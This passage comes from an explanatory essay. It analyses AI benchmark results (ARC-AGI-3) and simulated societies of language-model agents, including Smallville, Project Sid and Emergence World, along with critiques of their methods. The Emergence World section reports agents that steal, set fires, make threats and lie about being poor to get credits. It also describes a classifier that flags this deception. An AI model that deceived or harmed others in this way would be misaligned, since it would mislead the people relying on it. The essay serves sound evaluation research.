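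The 99.9% score seems the better estimate of what Astra can do at these games under good conditions, while 62.7% seems better for comparing it with other models. The harness cannot have supplied the ability by itself, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a general-purpose harness with memory and code tools that scored only 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. ARC Prize now reports results with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

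### Does practice spoil the novelty?

TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit may come from keeping a better record of play. Astra can perhaps still reason a little in its visible replies. But if it needs so little reasoning to master a supposedly unfamiliar game, the game may not have been very unfamiliar to it.

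ARC Prize believes that practice undermined versions 1 and 2. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen without anyone leaking a hidden task. A developer has a model generate and solve puzzles in the same format, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the successful reasoning. These generated puzzles recreate the template problem. After millions of rounds, the model has trained on something close to almost any puzzle the format allows, so it hardly needs to learn anything during the test.

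The evidence that models did practise on invented puzzles is weaker. Models receive ARC-AGI grids as numbers, while the public website shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, so it had clearly recognised the format. But versions 1 and 2 have many public tasks, and people have discussed ARC-AGI online since 2019. A model could easily learn the colour code from web pages without practising on millions of invented puzzles.

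Version 3 makes this kind of practice harder because the hidden games differ from the public ones. But a developer could invent thousands of small games that come without instructions and train a model on those. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and says it will discount such gains as far as possible. It can refuse to use a specialised harness, but it can't inspect a company's private training data.

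OpenAI had studied the public games closely by July, and its score with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% with its next flagship model, Astra. The increase doesn't show that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, because a better model would have scored higher even without that training.

If OpenAI did train Astra this way, the result would be less impressive by Chollet's definition, because Astra would have had far more practice than any human tester. The skill might also be narrow. TNW notes that Astra scored 61 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse at some tasks, including banking support and scientific programming. If Astra's general learning ability had improved as much as its ARC-AGI-3 score, we might expect a clearer improvement elsewhere. The comparison is only suggestive, since scores on such an index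 depend on many things besides learning quickly.

But practice can't explain the whole result. The human testers also had practice, since most adults have played games for years and know to look for keys that move things, bars that run down and goals to reach. They had never seen these particular games, though, and presumably neither had Astra. If practice on other games taught Astra to explore, form a theory and act on it in games with different mechanics, it acquired a fairly broad skill. It is still unclear how far that skill extends beyond small grid games.

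A fairer test of novelty would use models finished before the format was announced. The first scores on each version come closest to this. They were very low, but they probably understate general ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", which leads designers to choose tasks that current models fail. The harness also lowered the early scores on version 3. Later scores probably overstate general ability, because developers have had time to prepare.

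### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test and presented the model as a sign that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to draw that conclusion. It had already said when it launched version 3, before Astra's result, that saturation would not be proof of artificial general intelligence. Its main reason is that the games are tightly limited in format. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal that the player can reach. Much of life isn't like that. A person starting a business has to decide what is worth doing, and the same decision can turn out well one year and badly the next.

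The foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Success on 55 games cannot show that a system meets this definition, which covers every skill a human can acquire. The foundation designed the series to find what it calls the residual gap, the tasks that people still learn more easily than machines, and it expects to need new versions as models improve. For the next version, it is considering tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI systems can improve themselves.

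ARC Prize could always respond to a success by introducing another test, in which case no machine could ever pass. This would be a good objection if the new tests were becoming obscure or difficult for ordinary people, but at the moment it isn't hard to find easier ones. In the household robot tests described earlier, the same GPT-6 Astra struggled to figure out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms worked, which most people do whenever they stay in someone else's house.

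## What happened in the simulated towns?

A simulated town has many agents and no way to win, unlike an ARC-AGI-3 game, which has one player and a fixed goal. Researchers therefore let the agents run and then describe what they did. The results can look much more like human life than a solved grid does, but they are harder to credit to the model because a town needs a lot of other software to work.

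The best-known town is Smallville, which Park, O’Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, set out to fill with characters whose behaviour people would find believable. They compare these characters to animated Disney figures and explain in a footnote that describing an agent as going somewhere or doing something is shorthand and does not imply genuine agency. They measured believability and made no claim about general intelligence.

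### How a Smallville resident works

Smallville had 25 agents, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each agent began with a paragraph about its job, character and relationships, and the software split this paragraph into separate memories. John Lin, for instance, ran a pharmacy, loved his family, and liked to discuss local politics with a colleague.

At each step, the model writes a sentence about what the agent is doing, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal". Ordinary game code then finds a path to the right place and moves a cartoon figure along it. The same code determines which people and objects are close enough for the agent to notice.

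Two days of events would not have fitted into GPT-3.5's prompt, so the software stores everything an agent observes as dated English sentences in a file called the memory stream. Before each request, it scores the stored memories and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory is stored. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. For relevance, the software turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then measures how similar the lists are. It rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest 1, then adds the three with equal weight.

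Suppose Isabella, who runs the café, has only three memories, and someone asks her what she is looking forward to. The ratings, times and similarities below are invented. Each arrow points from a raw value to its rescaled value.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.70 → 0 | 1.00 |
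| Ordering decorations for the party | 20 | 0.905 → 0.49 | 6 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 1 | 2.20 |
| A friend described her break-up | 40 | 0.818 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.75 → 0.33 | 1.33 |

The memory about party decorations scores highest, so it goes into the model's prompt, and the model answers that Isabella is looking forward to the party. The model only had to pick out the one sentence in its prompt that described something to look forward to, although the answer looks like a person recalling what matters to her. The scoring also favours news that agents keep discussing, because a memory counts as recent again each time it is retrieved.

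Agents need more than a list of events to answer some questions well. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a simulated student, which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with, the version of him with only raw memories chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed in the dormitory. To get better answers, the researchers added a process called reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software gave the model the agent's last 100 memories and prompted it for questions they could answer. The software then retrieved relevant memories, prompted the model to draw general conclusions from them, and stored the conclusions as new memories. With these, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

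The last component is planning. Without it, Klaus ate lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch was plausible at each of those times. The software therefore prompts the model to write a rough plan of the day in five to eight parts, then to divide it into hours, and then into periods of 5 to 15 minutes. When an agent notices something, the software prompts the model again to choose whether the agent should react or continue with the plan. If two agents talk, the model writes each one's lines using that agent's memories.

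### Who found it believable?

To test the software's components, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after two game days, asking questions such as what they would do if their breakfast were burning. The same model answered using the full software and three reduced versions of it. A paid online worker also wrote answers in character for each agent. One hundred people then watched a replay of an agent's life and ranked the five sets of answers by believability.

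Park and colleagues converted the rankings to TrueSkill ratings, which work like chess ratings. The full version got 29.89. Removing reflection lowered this to 26.88, and removing planning as well lowered it to 25.64. The human workers got 22.95, and the version with no stored observations, reflections or plans came last with 21.21. All four machine versions used GPT-3.5, so the difference between 21.21 and 29.89 came from the software around the model.

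Park and colleagues describe that difference as eight standard deviations, which makes it sound bigger than it is. Their standard deviation measures the uncertainty in each average rating, which shrinks as more people take part, however much individual answers vary. If they used TrueSkill's usual settings, the effects are still large, since the ratings imply that people would prefer the full version to the one without memory about 93% of the time, and to the human workers about 88% of the time.

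But the human workers set a low standard for comparison, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The workers were not expert writers, and the only check on their work was whether their answers to one question were coherent and in character. The raters also judged interviews with single agents, so the ratings don't measure how believable the town was as a society.

### The party and the election

The famous results come from letting all 25 agents interact for two game days. At the start, only Isabella knew she was planning a Valentine's Day party at her café, and only Sam knew he was running for mayor. By the end, 13 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. Park and colleagues checked each agent's claim to know by finding the conversation in which it had heard the news. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222,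 out of 300 possible pairs.

Five of the 12 invited agents came to the party. Isabella had spent the previous day inviting people and decorating, with Maria's help, and Maria had asked Klaus to come as her date. The researchers put the party, its time and its place in Isabella's starting memories, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They did not script the invitations, the help with decorating or the date.

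When Park and colleagues interviewed the seven agents who stayed away, three said they had something else to do. The other four said they would like to go but had never put the party in their plans. The software may explain the omission, because it retrieved memories of the party when an interviewer asked about it, but the prompt for the day's plan contained only a general summary of the agent and of the previous day.

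Other mistakes came from the model's general knowledge. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Some agents walked into an occupied single bathroom in the dormitory, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. Isabella also announced that Sam would make a statement the next day, though he had never mentioned one to her. The agents were oddly agreeable, probably because OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful. When other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a networking session to Isabella's party, she rarely refused.

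Spreading news requires very little intelligence. Twelve agents can learn of a party through 12 conversations, and Isabella worked in a café where she met people all day. A crude program that repeated every piece of news at every meeting would probably have spread it further. Attending is more impressive, because an agent had to understand an invitation in ordinary English and plan to be in the right place at the right time. GPT-3.5 could do this at least some of the time, but the software stored the invitation and kept track of the time for it. The result therefore requires a model that can improvise sensible behaviour from a page of notes, which is a real ability but a much smaller one than living in a town for two days. It also comes from one two-day run, which cost thousands of dollars, so we don't know how often the party would succeed.

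### A thousand agents in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a report from the company Altera, describes much larger simulations, with 10 to more than 1,000 agents, in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. Each agent had ten modules running at once, for jobs such as memory, setting goals and judging other agents' feelings. A central controller kept each agent's words consistent with its actions, so that it wouldn't, for example, promise someone a pickaxe and then wander off to explore. Altera reports preliminary results in which agents took up specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on cultural and religious ideas. In one set of runs, 50 agents with different personalities lived together for over four hours, or 12 days in the game. They judged fairly accurately how likeable others were, but their relationships became more neutral when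 Altera removed the social modules.

The simpler tests of individual agents are better evidence about the model, because the game records which items an agent has collected. Starting with nothing, agents collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour, and the best got 30 to 40, about as many as a person with some experience of Minecraft. The more advanced items take several steps to get, since a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. Altera got this performance with GPT-4o but not with older models, so its software wasn't enough by itself. The software did help considerably, though, and agents collected fewer items without a module that compared what they expected to happen with what had happened.

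Specialised roles would require less of each model than the word "civilisation" suggests. A model has to choose a suitable job and stick to it, and the software can help it persist by keeping the job in the agent's memory and goals.

### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the startup Emergence AI, used five copies of the same town to compare societies running on different companies' models, which neither Smallville nor *Project Sid* had done. Most tests of agents last minutes or hours. According to the company's post about the project, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the aim was to find out what agents do when they run for weeks.

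Each of the five towns had ten agents and ran for 15 days, with the same map, roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns used a different model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had a mix of agents using all four models.

The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as sending messages, publishing blog posts and proposing laws. Many tools worked only in particular places. An agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. To recharge, it had to go home and spend credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant.

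Agents could also punch one another, steal credits and set buildings on fire. The rules prohibited all three, but the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, which every agent had to keep replenishing. The instructions then added that physical violence was criminal. The Conflict Mediator character was told to create conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary, and the Intel Specialist was told to take what it could. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. Some crime was therefore to be expected, and the more interesting result is how much the amount varied.

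| Town | Agents alive at the end | Actions that broke the law | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0% | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4% | 15 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |

(The mixed town's 1.4% is an estimate from the figures for its individual agents.)

Grok's town attracted the most attention because it was very violent and died out within four days. Agents die only when they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, so the violence could not have killed them directly. Gemini's town lost nobody despite having a higher crime rate than Grok's, and all the agents in GPT-5-mini's town died even though there was hardly any crime. Theft may have left some of Grok's agents unable to recharge, but violence alone doesn't explain which towns survived.

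Survival is the best test of ability here, because an agent dies when its energy runs out, whatever it says. The software made survival easier by showing each agent its energy level every turn, warning it that it would die at zero, and storing and summarising its memories. The model still had to choose sensible actions thousands of times and find a way to earn credits. The crime rate is better evidence of a model's willingness to follow rules than of its intelligence, since Gemini's agents stayed alive while burning down buildings.

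All five towns used the same software, so the differences must come from the models or from chance. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the general pattern was consistent, but they report numbers from only one representative run of each. They warn against using the results to rank models, partly because they chose cheaper models to save money. The models also weren't closely matched, since Sonnet is Anthropic's middle-sized model, GPT-5-mini is a small one, and the version of Grok had its reasoning mode switched off. The collapse of Grok's town is therefore weak evidence of how better models from the same company would do.

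### Laws, a newcomer and a monument

Akkil and colleagues describe Claude's town as a stable, deliberative democracy. Its agents considered 58 proposals and cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour. On the researchers' own scale, anything above 85% counts as rubber-stamping. But a proposal passed automatically once seven of the ten agents supported it, including its author, so it needed only six votes from the others. Six votes on each of 58 proposals would make 348, close to the actual total. Voting on most proposals must have ended almost as soon as the sixth supporter voted, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of what the remaining agents thought.

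The model had to write coherent proposals and respond to those of other agents. The software supplied the town hall, the threshold, and an administrator (another language model) that put approved laws into effect. In the mixed town, the administrator marked a proposal to create a new resident called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing, and two of them published a welcome letter about how the arrival would change everything. An administrative error had led to behaviour that could look like a religious community waiting for a saviour.

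Another resident of the mixed town, a Claude agent called Lovely, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 recorded actions that included four predictions, each with a probability. It also built a brick monument to agents that had died. These activities are not very surprising, because Lovely's role was to preserve the town's history and create rituals, and every agent had instructions that praised scientific discovery. Producing a sound analysis would be much more impressive. Akkil and colleagues offer the post as an example of coordinated intellectual work but do not rely on its figures. Scoring the four predictions against what happened would have tested Lovely's ability better than noting that it made them.

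### Did the agents influence one another?

Akkil and colleagues also argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. Grok's agents broke the law in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude's agents broke the law slightly more often in the mixed town than in their own. One of them, Kade, had committed no crimes in Claude's town. In the mixed town, it threatened a Gemini agent called Flora and robbed it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice.

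Kade's case is a quite convincing example of retaliation, because its message to Flora listed the fires. The change in Grok's agents is harder to interpret. The figure for Grok's own town covers all ten roles, including the Conflict Mediator, but in the mixed town Grok ran only three roles and Gemini ran the Conflict Mediator. A fair comparison would use the same three characters in both towns. Individual agents also differed greatly. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, while the third Gemini agent committed three.

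### How many crimes and lies were there?

Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported 180 crimes in Grok's town. A different count by Akkil and colleagues gives 414. For that count, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five towns and flagged apparent violations. It flagged failed attempts as well as successful crimes, and could also flag an agent's later notes about a theft. Akkil and colleagues therefore count crimes from the record of agents' successful tool uses instead.

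Lies leave no such record, so the researchers used the classifier to flag possible lies and then checked each flag against the logs. For example, if an agent begged for a credit, saying it had none left, they could look up its balance.

| Town | Flagged as deception | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
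| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The classifier flagged nothing in GPT-5-mini's town. Some of its false alarms were true accusations. One Gemini agent complained that another had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the classifier marked this as a fabrication, although both crimes appear in the logs.

Claude's town had no crime but the most confirmed lies, nearly all of them false claims of poverty. Akkil and colleagues conclude that a town can be the safest by one measure and the least honest by another. However, Claude's town had 18 lies in 15 days, or about 1.2 a day, and Grok's had four in four days, or one a day, so the two towns may have been about equally dishonest. Claude's total is also inflated because the same lie told to five agents counted five times. All 29 of its flags, including the experiments, came from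 about six episodes.

Akkil and colleagues attribute 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. They also count Kade's threat as a violation, although their definition covers only punches, theft and arson. These problems don't change the contrast between a peaceful town and a violent one, but they are good reasons not to rely on exact totals.

The agents also talked about corruption much more than they engaged in it, so their conversations alone would give a misleading picture. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two traded votes. One involved no money, and in the other the recipient returned the payment. They found no completed bribes.

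## Does the social behaviour come from the agents or from the experiment?

A simulated society can support two different claims. One is that it models human society well enough for researchers to use it to study rumours or try out a policy. The other is that its agents have some ability, such as understanding one another or solving problems together. The first claim can be true without the second. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, give the example of Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, which showed that a very simple rule about where to live is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. The model explains something about real cities, although its agents have no intelligence. The second claim can also be true without the first, since agents that always found the best bargain would show ability but would not behave like real shoppers.

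Both claims are in trouble if the behaviour came from the way the researchers set up the experiment.

### Instructions that contain the outcome

Maria's crush on Klaus made a date in Smallville likely from the start, and one character in Emergence World had instructions to create conflict. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), co-written by Maarten Sap, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who criticised the Microsoft paper on GPT-4, examined how common such prompting is. It checked 576 studies from 350 papers against six conditions, whose initials form the name PIMMUR.

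| Condition | What it requires | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, values or personalities | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to a summary that the researchers wrote | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
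| Unawareness | Models can't work out what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six. The percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge, so the true rates are probably lower.

Six recent models assessed each study for minimal control, using its prompts and stated goal. A study failed if at least three models flagged something that could steer the agents towards that goal. This measure is rough, since GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28.0% of the studies while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73.1%, and the models often flagged ordinary personality descriptions that human experts considered necessary.

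A better control is to delete the suspicious instruction and run the simulation again. The researchers did this with an experiment on fake news. Two of 30 agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo received a false story, and the agents then talked for 20 rounds. The original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. On average, 56.1% of the agents believed the story at the end with this instruction, compared with 32.8% without it. When the instruction was removed, agents often asked for independent verification. The instruction therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the effect.

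The researchers also repeated a version of the telephone game, in which 15 agents pass a message down a line. The original prompt told the agents to be "as accurate as possible", and the message survived fairly well. When the researchers removed those words, its meaning drifted significantly faster. The drift did not differ significantly from the drift when agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible, though the statistics don't rule out a real difference. People who play this game usually do try to be accurate, so the original instruction had some justification, but the agents were accurate mostly because they were told to be.

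### Agents that recognise the experiment

Language models' training data describes many famous social science experiments, and a model that recognises one may reproduce the textbook result. To test this, the researchers gave six models the original instructions for the studies and asked what each simulation was about and what its designers expected to happen. A model had to name the phenomenon and describe how it works, and three judgements by language models determined whether it had done so. The models recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases. An earlier check with older models gave 50.8%, and the researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the earlier check covered only 39 papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

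Recognition was most common for classic economic games. None of the bargaining studies passed the test, but 87.5% of the studies of open-ended agent societies did.

A model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it otherwise, so a simulation of friendships among three agents provides better evidence. According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, groups of three tend towards stable, or "balanced", patterns, such as one in which my enemy's enemy is my friend. The original prompt listed who liked whom and had the agents choose whether their new opinion of each other would be positive or negative. The groups ended up balanced 60.7% of the time, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In a redesigned version, the agents had personalities, worked out the relationships from conversation, and described their opinions in their own words. The figure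 fell to 34.4%, and an agent whose two friends hated each other typically said the situation was awkward but stayed friends with both.

*The PIMMUR Principles* says that the balance "vanishes", which seems too strong. If balance requires both members of every pair to feel the same way about each other, only 5 of the 64 starting arrangements (about 8%) were balanced, so a final figure of 34.4% would still be a clear move towards balance. Some of the drop may also come from a change in measurement, because in the redesign a program had to judge whether each description was positive or negative.

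The remaining two reproductions had mixed results:

- **Following the herd.** The original experiment told GPT-4o mini how many other agents had chosen each answer to a question. In the new version, the model had to gather this from conversation. It changed its answer less often, and in some settings the effect vanished. But ten votes are stronger evidence than a short chat, so we would expect people to change their minds less often too.
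- **Making friends.** Agents joined a network one at a time and chose up to three friends. The original prompt listed how many friends everyone had, while the new version hid this and let newcomers talk to everybody first. The result survived, as a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest. The new version had 300 agents instead of 2,500, so it could easily have missed a difference.

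Three of the five effects became weaker, one survived, and the accuracy in the telephone game largely disappeared. These results are a serious warning about such studies, though less dramatic than the paper's statement that reported effects often vanish or reverse.

### The same instructions in a different format

Prompt details that nobody thought important can also affect the outcome. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers described the same strategic, points-maximising character as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each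 version 30 times.

When GPT-5.2 played both sides, its cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. Against an opponent that always cooperated, a player given the table earned 2.00 more points per round than one given the paragraph. Cooperating with such an opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the player must have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the paragraph.

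The format changed cooperation by 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms also made GPT-5.2 more cooperative, but changing how the prompt displayed past rounds made little difference.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on regulating AI. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing the length of the agents' memory had no significant effect. Starting with slightly more connections between like-minded agents raised the share more, from 46.2% to 54.2%. The researchers don't treat this result as a flaw, because connections should matter in a real social network too.

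They recommend a robustness audit, in which researchers vary such choices before drawing conclusions. The audit covers real changes to the design, such as a different network, and changes that should make no difference, such as a new format for the same text. A claim about policy needs a more thorough audit than a tentative hypothesis.

This advice applies equally to claims about ability. If we saw GPT-5.2 play in either format alone, its behaviour could look like a deliberate strategy. But a player with a stable understanding of the game would be unlikely to switch from trust to betrayal because someone rearranged the instructions.

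### One model playing every part

In most simulated societies, the same model plays every character. Wu and colleagues argue that models tend to act as an "average persona", giving typical answers and leaving out much of the variety found among people. In a game where players choose numbers, for example, GPT-4 picked popular human choices such as 33, 50 and 66 but chose less popular numbers far less often than people did. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half assessed variation. Of those that did, most found less variation than in human populations.

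The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model shows why variation between people matters. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to join a protest, and each will join once a certain number of others have. If one person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99, the first person starts and everyone eventually joins. If all 100 people need 50 others instead, nobody starts, even though the average threshold is almost the same.

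Agents that are believable one at a time can therefore form a very unrealistic society. This is the validity gap in the title of *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026). Flaws in individual agents spread or grow as the agents interact. A realistic group doesn't prove that its members are realistic either, since simulated birds that follow only three rules can form realistic flocks.

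The obvious control is to measure how much the agents' behaviour varies and compare it with data on people. A study can meet the PIMMUR profile condition just by assigning its agents occupations, but Wu and colleagues point out that different descriptions don't guarantee different behaviour. The shared model also matters for claims about ability, because agreement among 25 copies of one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent judges.

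### Agreeing on a letter

Training text contains many stories about parties, elections and monuments, so agents may produce these things because the stories are familiar. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying an outcome that no text could determine in advance. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli did this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), using the naming game, a standard experiment on how groups come to share a word or custom.

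The main version had 24 agents and ten letters. At each step, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions, including both agents' choices and the points. It did not mention a wider population or any reward for general agreement. Agents that choose at random match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points per interaction, so they have a strong incentive to find a better way of choosing.

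In every population, one letter eventually took over, by the fifteenth round with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and later with the older Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. So did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet, and they consistently settled on A because individual agents already strongly preferred it.

In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents had no significant preference on their first turn. On their second, they nearly always chose the letter their partner had just chosen. They repeated their own letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

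On the third turn, the model began to favour M. After playing M and then Q and failing to match both times, it chose M 85% of the time. After playing Q and then M and failing both times, it chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85% of the time. Groups then tended to settle on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that emerges from individually unbiased agents, but the agents were unbiased only on their first turn. The uneven response to past failures is a property of a single model reading a list, and one could measure it without any group, though interaction does produce the lists and amplify the effect.

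The researchers also tested how easily a minority could overturn an established letter. After all the agents had agreed on one, the researchers added committed agents that always chose the other. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2% in Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67% in Llama 2, a majority. In an earlier experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

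### The dispute over training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. One was that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of words down to the matching one after a success, so the agent trivially repeats it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this rule is a normal part of the naming game and doesn't explain agreement across the whole group. Different pairs will succeed with different words, and if they all stuck to their first success, the group would never agree. The published choices also show agents switching straight after a match in a few cases, so the code apparently didn't dictate their choices.

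The more serious objection was that the models may have learned from published research how such games turn out. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's rules, ten times each, and asked whether they recognised the setup, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would settle on one option. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that we can't tell from the results whether the agents are organising themselves or reproducing their training data.

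In reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population. The models always answered that it was one opponent, so they don't seem to have been reproducing remembered text about populations. They also could not have learned from any text which letter would win. Finally, committed minorities changed the outcome, which could not have happened if the models had been reproducing a fixed one.

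This convincingly rules out a memorised ending, but the models could still be following a memorised rule. "Repeat what worked, and otherwise copy your partner" is ordinary advice that a model could have learned from many kinds of text, and it explains much of the agreement. Wu and colleagues mention the voter model, in which every agent only copies others and the population reliably reaches consensus. If one agent never changes its choice, everyone else eventually adopts it. Flint Ashery and colleagues' own results support this explanation, because a simple mathematical model of the naming game closely matched the language models' success rates.

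The shared letter emerged from interaction, as Flint Ashery and colleagues say, and their experiment is a good way to study how machine populations behave. They explicitly did not treat the agents as stand-ins for people. But the experiment provides almost no evidence of general intelligence, because agents that could only copy would also agree on a letter.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a new game, which would help show whether agents can work out a good rule for themselves. The PIMMUR researchers propose using models trained only on historical text, which should know nothing about later experiments. Such a model would still have read about parties and elections, so this control would suit the naming game better than Smallville.

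### Mistaking fluent talk for understanding

Observers can also overestimate agents because they talk so well, which Taillandier and colleagues call the fluency fallacy. They cite a recent version of the Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human participant 73% of the time. This is impressive evidence of conversational ability, but it doesn't show that the model makes decisions as a person would, or that it would still behave like a person if circumstances changed.

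One control is to score only what agents do and ignore what they say, which would discount the uncompleted bribes in Emergence World. Taillandier and colleagues also want simulations to explain more than minimal rule-based agents can. For Smallville, such agents could be ones that repeat the news at every meeting.

They also warn against "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment, such as an accurate street map, makes the agents' untested behaviour look more credible.

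### A group against one agent

To find out whether a society adds any intelligence, researchers need to compare it with a single agent that uses the same total amount of computing. Ten agents use roughly ten times as much computing as one agent working for the same time, and extra computing often improves results without any cooperation.

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent. If eleven agents running this model vote on the answer, they will be right about 75% of the time. One agent that answers eleven times and takes its most common answer will do equally well, so discussion among the agents has added something only if the group beats 75%. The group should also beat a single agent that uses the group's whole compute budget on one long attempt, with the same tools and information.

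The naming game can't provide this comparison, because a single agent has nobody to agree with. Ye and colleagues include what they call a single-agent setting, but it has one model playing against a fixed strategy. The PIMMUR version of the herd experiment comes closer, since it used thousands of questions with known answers. But the researchers told the other agents to argue for a particular option and measured how often the model gave in, not whether discussion made the model more accurate.

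Minecraft would be a better setting, because the game records what agents collect. Researchers could let 25 agents play for an hour, then give one agent the same total amount of computation and enough playing time to use it. If the group collected more kinds of items, the researchers would need to repeat the group run without communication, since 25 agents can search more places than one even if they never cooperate. If the group that could communicate still collected more kinds of items than the group that couldn't, working together would have helped. That improvement would come from the whole system, including the software that carries the messages, and the individual agents might be no more capable than before.

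## How much of Moltbook was the work of AI agents?

The researchers who built the simulated towns knew what instructions each agent had. On Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, thousands of people connected their own agents, and nobody recorded what each owner had told their agents to do.

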